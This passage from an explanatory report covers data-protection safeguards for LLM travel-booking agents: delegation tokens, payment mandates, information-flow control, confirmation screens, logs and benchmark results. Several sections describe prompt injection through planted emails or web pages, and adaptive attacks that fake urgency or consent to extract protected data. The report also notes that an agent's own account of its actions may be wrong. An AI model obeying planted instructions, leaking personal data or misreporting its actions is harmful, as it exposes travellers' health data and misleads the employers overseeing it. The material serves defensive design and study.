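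| Unchecked input and unsupervised action | Sensitive data | It answers anyone automatically, but only with public information such as opening hours |

The middle option is harder than it looks, because a message from a colleague's account may quote an outsider's email or come from someone who has stolen the account.

The Lisbon agent also breaks the rule, since it reads outside web pages, can find health data in the mailbox, and pays by itself. The employer could split the work between two components. One would search hotel sites without knowing who is travelling and return only a price, dates and whether the room is step-free. The other would hold the travellers' details and receive only those fixed fields from the first, which leave little room for planted instructions. The employee would then approve the payment. This design would lose any information that doesn't fit the fields, such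 as a notice that the hotel's lift is out of order in May.

The AEPD presents the rule as a cybersecurity minimum, and an agent can follow it and still break data protection law. For example, an agent that reads only the company's own personnel files and automatically ranks staff for a project abroad follows the rule because it has no unchecked input. It may still use outdated records, more data than it needs or health information it has no right to use, and its ranking may be an unlawful automated decision. The rule also does not prevent agents from oversharing when nobody is attacking them. Where the rule relies on human supervision, the weaknesses of human reviewers limit its protection, and the AEPD warns organisations against blaming a supervisor for faults in the system's design.

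Freshfields' *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* calls the Spanish guidance the current benchmark for organisations under the GDPR, because no other European regulator had published anything as detailed on agents. But this is a law firm's advice, and regulators outside Spain don't have to adopt the rule.

### Credentials and delegation records

Many services give outside software access through OAuth, the standard behind "connect your account" buttons. The service issues a token, a string of characters that replaces the password and can limit what the software may do and for how long. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth relies on assumptions about human users that don't hold for agents. Developers who apply it unchanged end up either reusing the user's own token, which makes the agent indistinguishable from the user, or issuing a broad, permanent key.

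A narrow credential for the Lisbon trip would let the agent see only when two people are free during one week in May, and it would expire that evening. This supports data minimisation and the GDPR's security duty in Article 32, because an attacker who stole the credential couldn't use it to reach anything else. However, the employer has more set-up work to do, and tasks stall when a credential expires or turns out to be too narrow. Sometimes the employer can't issue a narrow credential, because a mail service offers access to the whole mailbox or none of it.

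A better token identifies both the user and the agent. In an "on-behalf-of" exchange, the agent presents its own credential with the user's token and receives a new token that lists the two separately. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends this exchange because it creates an auditable link between user and agent from the first step. The mail server's log can then show that the travel agent searched the mailbox on the employee's behalf, instead of showing only her name.

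*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) adds a delegation token that the user signs digitally. The token refers to her identity and the agent's, and sets out the agent's powers, when they expire and how to revoke them. A simplified record for the Lisbon trip might look like this.

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | D-2048 | Every log entry can refer to it |
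| User | Employee 4471 | Shows who delegated the task |
| Agent | Travel agent, version 3.2 | Separates its actions from hers |
| Task | Book Lisbon, 12–14 May, for two named travellers | Fixes the purpose |
| May read | Free and busy times for that week; both staff travel forms | Keeps the agent out of the mailbox |
| May send | Names, contact details, dates, room type | Limits what leaves the company |
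| May contact | Two approved booking services | Fixes the recipients |
| May spend | Up to €1,400, after she approves the final booking | Limits the financial loss |
| May pass on | The hotel search, without travellers' names | Limits any second agent |
| Valid | 3 March, 09:00 to 18:00 | Ends the access automatically |
| Revocation | Company access page | Lets her stop the agent early |
| Signature | Her digital signature over all the fields | Reveals later changes |

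The record omits the colleague's impairment because everyone who checks the record would see it. The record also proves only what the employee authorised, so if the employer relies on the colleague's consent to tell the hotel about his needs, the employer needs separate evidence of that consent.

If the travel agent passes the hotel search to another agent, the second agent should receive fewer powers. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, requires this narrowing at each step. Some tokens enforce it cryptographically, so a recipient can remove powers from a token but not add them. However, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model may choose the original scope. If the model gives the travel agent access to the entire mailbox, the cryptography will enforce that scope even though it is too broad.

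Revocation is also awkward when many people share an agent. VERA, one system covered by that review, lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent authorisation remains valid. One employee therefore cannot disable the travel agent for everyone, but if she cancels her own delegation, the agent can still reach the same calendar through a colleague's delegation.

Delegation records are of limited use until outside services check them. A booking service that receives only an ordinary login can't check what the employee authorised, and one that recognises the agent may refuse it.

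### Payment mandates

A payment mandate is a signed record of what a buyer approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, introduced two main kinds. If the buyer is present, she signs a *cart mandate* that lists the exact purchase and price. If she wants the agent to buy something later without her, she signs an *intent mandate* with conditions such as a maximum price.

These records are more useful under payment law than under data protection law, since they help a bank or shop show whether the buyer authorised a payment. In the case of the trip booked for the wrong month, an intent mandate that specified May would be good evidence that the March booking exceeded the employee's instructions. A signed cart mandate for March would be evidence against her, even if she had overlooked the date.

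*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a similar method for other actions, called SUDP, which ties a user's approval to a standardised description of one operation, so an agent can't reuse her approval of one hotel booking for a different one. However, the method interrupts the user again and creates another detailed record of what she bought or did.

### Filters, memory and tool lists

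A filter checks data before it reaches the model or leaves the organisation. The filter in *ToolMinimize* (2026) applies data minimisation by rewriting an agent's request to a tool so that it exposes less. If the agent tried to send the booking service the colleague's whole email, such a filter might pass on only "step-free room". Every filter takes time to run, and it will sometimes remove a detail the task needed or miss a sensitive one in unfamiliar wording.

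*Information-flow control* depends less on wording. Conventional software attaches a label to each piece of data, and anything the agent derives from that data keeps the label. If the colleague's message is labelled "health", so is the agent's summary that he "prefers the ground floor", and a fixed rule can stop both from reaching a manager. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to developers who can adopt only one advanced safeguard. In their comparison, it was the only one that covered both inferences drawn across sessions and harmless-looking disclosures that together reveal something sensitive.

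A weakness of checking an agent's actions against data labels is that the labels spread. Once an agent has read one health message, the software may label everything the agent writes afterwards as health data and block an ordinary itinerary. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tests agents that ask for human approval only when an action fails this check, so they don't interrupt the user at every step.

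To control memory, the AEPD suggests separate compartments with deletion dates for each type of data. It also suggests letting users switch off persistent memory, at least for risky subtasks, which would stop planted instructions from surviving there too. These measures serve purpose limitation and storage limitation, the rule against keeping data longer than necessary, and they make erasure requests easier to carry out. But the agent also forgets useful things, so the colleague may have to state his needs again next year.

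An allowed-tool list names the services an agent may call for a particular task, so the employer knows in advance who may receive personal data. The AEPD suggests building each list from a catalogue that records every service's version and reliability. The list limits the agent's options, and someone has to maintain it. Some developers instead have a model choose the tools from the user's request, a method that *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes in its comparisons. This saves work, but the list may be wrong if the model misreads the request.

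### Confirmation before irreversible steps

The AEPD wants people to approve certain actions in advance, especially sending messages, making payments and permanently deleting data. It also wants approval for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work, and would let users set their own limits. Confirmation protects the integrity and confidentiality of data and can provide some evidence of authorisation. But confirming actions takes attention, and people who see too many prompts stop reading them.

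A confirmation screen for the Lisbon trip should therefore show what the employee can judge: the hotel, the dates, the total price, whether she can cancel, and which details about her colleague the hotel will receive. A screen showing only "Allow booking tool?" would record her click but give her little information. The agent doesn't need to ask before comparing room prices, because she loses nothing if it compares the wrong ones.

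The AEPD also suggests circuit breakers, which stop an agent automatically when it enters a loop or tries to transfer an unusual amount of data. It warns that piling up such measures without evidence that each one works is "security theatre".

### What the defences achieve and what they cost

The largest of the evaluations, in *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026), covers 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences involving email, calendars, notes and social media. Its agents plan each disclosure before acting. The planning stage lists the data an agent intends to send, what each recipient already knows and what that recipient could infer. It then approves, revises or blocks the plan, or asks the user. When revising a plan, it first tries to leave data out, then to make it less precise, then to mask it.

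| Model | Tasks with a privacy failure, before and after | Average task score out of 100, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.8% → 3.4% | 84.6 → 75.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.5% → 5.0% | 97.0 → 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% → 6.6% | 96.4 → 90.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.6% → 4.9% | 92.2 → 76.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 31.9% → 9.3% | 89.2 → 78.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.5% → 6.0% | 90.2 → 71.6 |

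The defence reduced privacy failures by between 53% and 80%, but they still accumulated over a sequence of about six tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result with the defence, with no detected failure in 81.7% of sequences. As in earlier tests, just telling an agent to protect privacy did little, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate rose from 10.5% to 13.7% with that instruction.

Much of the lost performance may be avoidable. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 240 tasks with the defence that it had completed without it, but in 201 of them the agent leaked nothing either way. Its plans had usually left out something the task needed. With the defence, the agent also took 3.9 times as long to run and used 2.9 times as much text.

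Asking the user improved the results, but GPT-5.4 did so in 89.4% of tasks, which would make it tiresome to use. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in only 3.1%. A model simulated the user and accepted most plans, so the test can't show how real people would respond. Gemini models also helped create the test and judged the results.

*Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three defences in conversations where one agent tried to get both permitted and protected information from a second agent. A privacy prompt gave the second agent general instructions at the start. A guard model blocked messages it considered unsafe. An instructor model read incoming material and advised the second agent before it replied.

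| Defence | Protected items kept private | Permitted items shared | Protected items kept private after attackers adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 81.2% | 8.8% |
| Privacy prompt | 48.1% | 73.1% | 11.8% |
| Guard model | 47.0% | 82.0% | 19.6% |
| Instructor model | 75.9% | 86.9% | 38.1% |

The instructor model protected more data and also helped the agent share what it should, so protecting privacy doesn't always make an agent less useful. The guard model sometimes treated sensitive data as safe to forward because nobody had blocked its arrival. Attackers who adapted their tactics, for example by faking urgency or consent, defeated every defence more than half the time. Training the instructor on such failures raised its protection against these attacks to 79.5%. The comparison in the table used only 15 scenarios, each run five times.

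Fixed limits outside the model are harder to bypass through persuasion. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests a system that checks an agent's scope, budget and earlier actions before each tool call. On AgentDojo, a common test covering banking, travel and office work, the system lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's task success by 8.6 percentage points, with simulated human approval for some actions. In a smaller test with 24 AgentDojo tasks, *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* reports that two sets of access controls blocked every attacker-directed call a model attempted (seven of seven and three of three). Without an attack, the GPT model's task success fell by 13 points under one set and 8 under the other, but the sample was too small to rule out zero loss.

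Fixed limits and privacy reasoning address different failures. An allowed-tool list will stop the Lisbon agent from sending anything to an unknown website, however persuasive the planted text, but it won't keep the agent from telling an approved hotel too much, because that takes some judgement about what the hotel needs. An employer that uses both should let the fixed limits prevail when the two conflict. In Staab and colleagues' system, nothing enforces the approved plan, so the agent can depart from it.

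### The documents an employer needs

An employer needs three documents before it switches the agent on. The first is a *data-flow map*, which shows what data moves where, who receives it and which copies remain. The GDPR doesn't require a map by that name, but the other duties are hard to meet without one. The table of fourteen flows at the start is a simple example.

The *record of processing activities* required by Article 30 lists the purposes, the categories of people and data, the recipients, any transfers abroad, the planned deletion dates and, where possible, the security measures. "Travel booking" could be one entry for the whole company. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees are partly exempt, but not for regular processing or special category data, so a small firm using an LLM agent to book travel would probably still need an entry.

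A *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA) analyses risks to people before processing starts. Article 35 requires one when processing is likely to put people at high risk. The AEPD says that using an agent doesn't automatically trigger this duty, but the employer must review the risks again and update any existing assessment. European regulators listed nine warning signs in their 2017 guidelines and generally expect an assessment when two are present. At least three apply to the Lisbon agent: sensitive data, people in a weaker position (employees) and new technology.

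An entry for one step of the trip could read as follows.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Find out whether a traveller has access needs |
| People and data | The colleague's health data; unpredictable data about others in the mailbox |
| Purpose and legal basis | Book a suitable room; legitimate interests, plus an Article 9 exception |
| Necessity | Searching the mailbox is unnecessary, because the company can ask him |
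| Main risks | The agent tells the hotel too much; a planted email redirects the agent; a manager later sees the stored note |
| Risk before changes | High |
| Measures | No mailbox access; one question on the travel form; approved booking services only; a separate memory entry, deleted after 12 months |
| Evidence | 200 test bookings for invented travellers, some with planted instructions |
| Remaining risk | Low to medium, because the booking service keeps its own record |
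| Owner and review | Head of travel; yearly and after any change of model |

The entry is useful because it changes the design by removing the agent's access to the mailbox. If the remaining risk were still high, Article 36 would require the employer to consult the regulator before starting.

The number of tests also matters. If none of the 200 bookings leaks, the employer can be about 95% confident that the leak rate on similar bookings is below 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%. After 20 clean tests, the same rule of thumb only puts the rate below 15%. Neither figure applies to attacks unlike those in the tests, or to a new model if the provider replaces the one tested.

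An assessment should also cover lasting errors. A Mondaq article on the ICO's January report notes that false information a model invents can quickly become embedded in a system and do more damage once it is in the agent's memory. For example, a wrong note that the colleague can't fly could affect every later trip.

### The ICO's 30 requests for evidence

The ICO's October call for evidence isn't binding, but it shows the kinds of proof a regulator may later look for. Rijo sorted its 30 requests by theme and picked out the most specific in each. The last column applies them to the Lisbon trip.

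| Theme | Requests | Most specific request | What the employer could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data security | 5 | Structured logs of the agent's identity and actions, with tamper-evident records | Log entries that name the travel agent and record D-2048 |
| Transparency | 8 | Summaries and audit trails of what an agent did and with whose data | A short report to both travellers after the booking |
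| Accountability | 5 | What developers should tell deployers about controller and processor roles | The provider's list of data flows and roles |
| Automated decisions | 5 | How logs support lawful decisions made in several stages | Who approved what, and what they saw |
| Fairness and purpose limitation | 3 | Real examples of compatibility assessments | The reasons for not reusing the old email |
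| Lawful processing | 4 | How companies assess legitimate interests for training models that direct agents | Probably nothing, unless the employer trains such a model |

The most practical of these is a report to both travellers, because the colleague otherwise sees none of the agent's work. The report could show that the agent read his travel form, sent his name and room type to one booking service, and is storing one note until next March.

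Naming the agent in the log protects the employee if someone later accuses her of searching a colleague's messages. The conventional software that runs the tools should write the log, because the agent's account of what it did may be wrong.

In a *tamper-evident* log, later changes leave a trace. In a common design, the software calculates a short fingerprint from each entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. An auditor who kept a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the change, but can't tell from the fingerprint whether the original entry was true or complete.

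### Detailed logs and data minimisation

A more complete log of an agent's actions holds more personal data. The AEPD wants organisations to keep enough information to trace data through every stage and repeat a decision, including the inputs and the model's settings. But it also wants logs to contain only essential information, with pseudonyms and expiry dates.

An employer can ease the conflict by storing events separately from content. An event entry might show that at 10:42 the travel agent opened the colleague's travel form under record D-2048 and sent one field to the booking service. The entry doesn't need to include what the field contained. The content can go into a restricted store that the employer empties after a few weeks, while the event entries stay for as long as the employer might have to answer a complaint.

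Tamper-evident logs make erasure harder because deleting an old entry breaks the chain of fingerprints. The employer can avoid this by storing the content elsewhere and keeping only its fingerprint in the chain. But someone who holds the fingerprint of a short phrase such as "needs step-free room" could test likely phrases until one matched. Adding a secret random value to the content before calculating the fingerprint prevents this, and the employer can delete that value along with the content.

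Once the content is gone, the employer can prove that the agent sent one field to the hotel, but not its exact words. That seems a reasonable loss for a hotel booking. When a job applicant is rejected, the employer has a much better case for keeping the full inputs until the time for a claim has passed, because the applicant may need to challenge the reasoning months later.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

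Singapore has relied on guidance written specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in January 2026. The AEPD cites it as a possible guide for organisations. Under the framework, organisations should assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout an agent's life, and help users act responsibly. Much of this resembles the AEPD's own advice, including limits on an agent's tools and data, and human approval at important points.

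The framework is voluntary, so a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it. But Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act is binding, and it still applies when an agent handles personal data. The AEPD's guidance isn't law, but it interprets the GDPR, which the AEPD can enforce with fines.

*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that Singapore's government released a starter kit in October 2026, after accounts of agents acting in unintended ways. The kit checks which tools an agent used, what data it accessed and what decisions it made. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step approach that includes identifying risks and designing tests, as well as an accreditation programme for outside testing companies.

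A voluntary testing kit for agents addresses a weakness in the European approach. The GDPR requires employers to demonstrate compliance but doesn't say how to test an agent, and a well-written impact assessment can describe safeguards that fail in use. A small company could use the kit to produce test results for its assessment. But the companies that most need testing may be the least likely to volunteer, and employees can't force them to follow voluntary guidance.

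*Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reported on 7 October that Singapore's ministers considered existing guidelines applicable to agents but were reviewing protections. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) adds that the government was strengthening its frameworks to account for greater autonomy. On 4 November, Senior Minister of State Jasmin Lau told Parliament that Singapore was developing safeguards and standards with industry, regulators and international partners, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). She was replying to a motion on a national digital identity infrastructure. Such infrastructure could eventually give delegation records like the one for Lisbon a common way to confirm who signed them.
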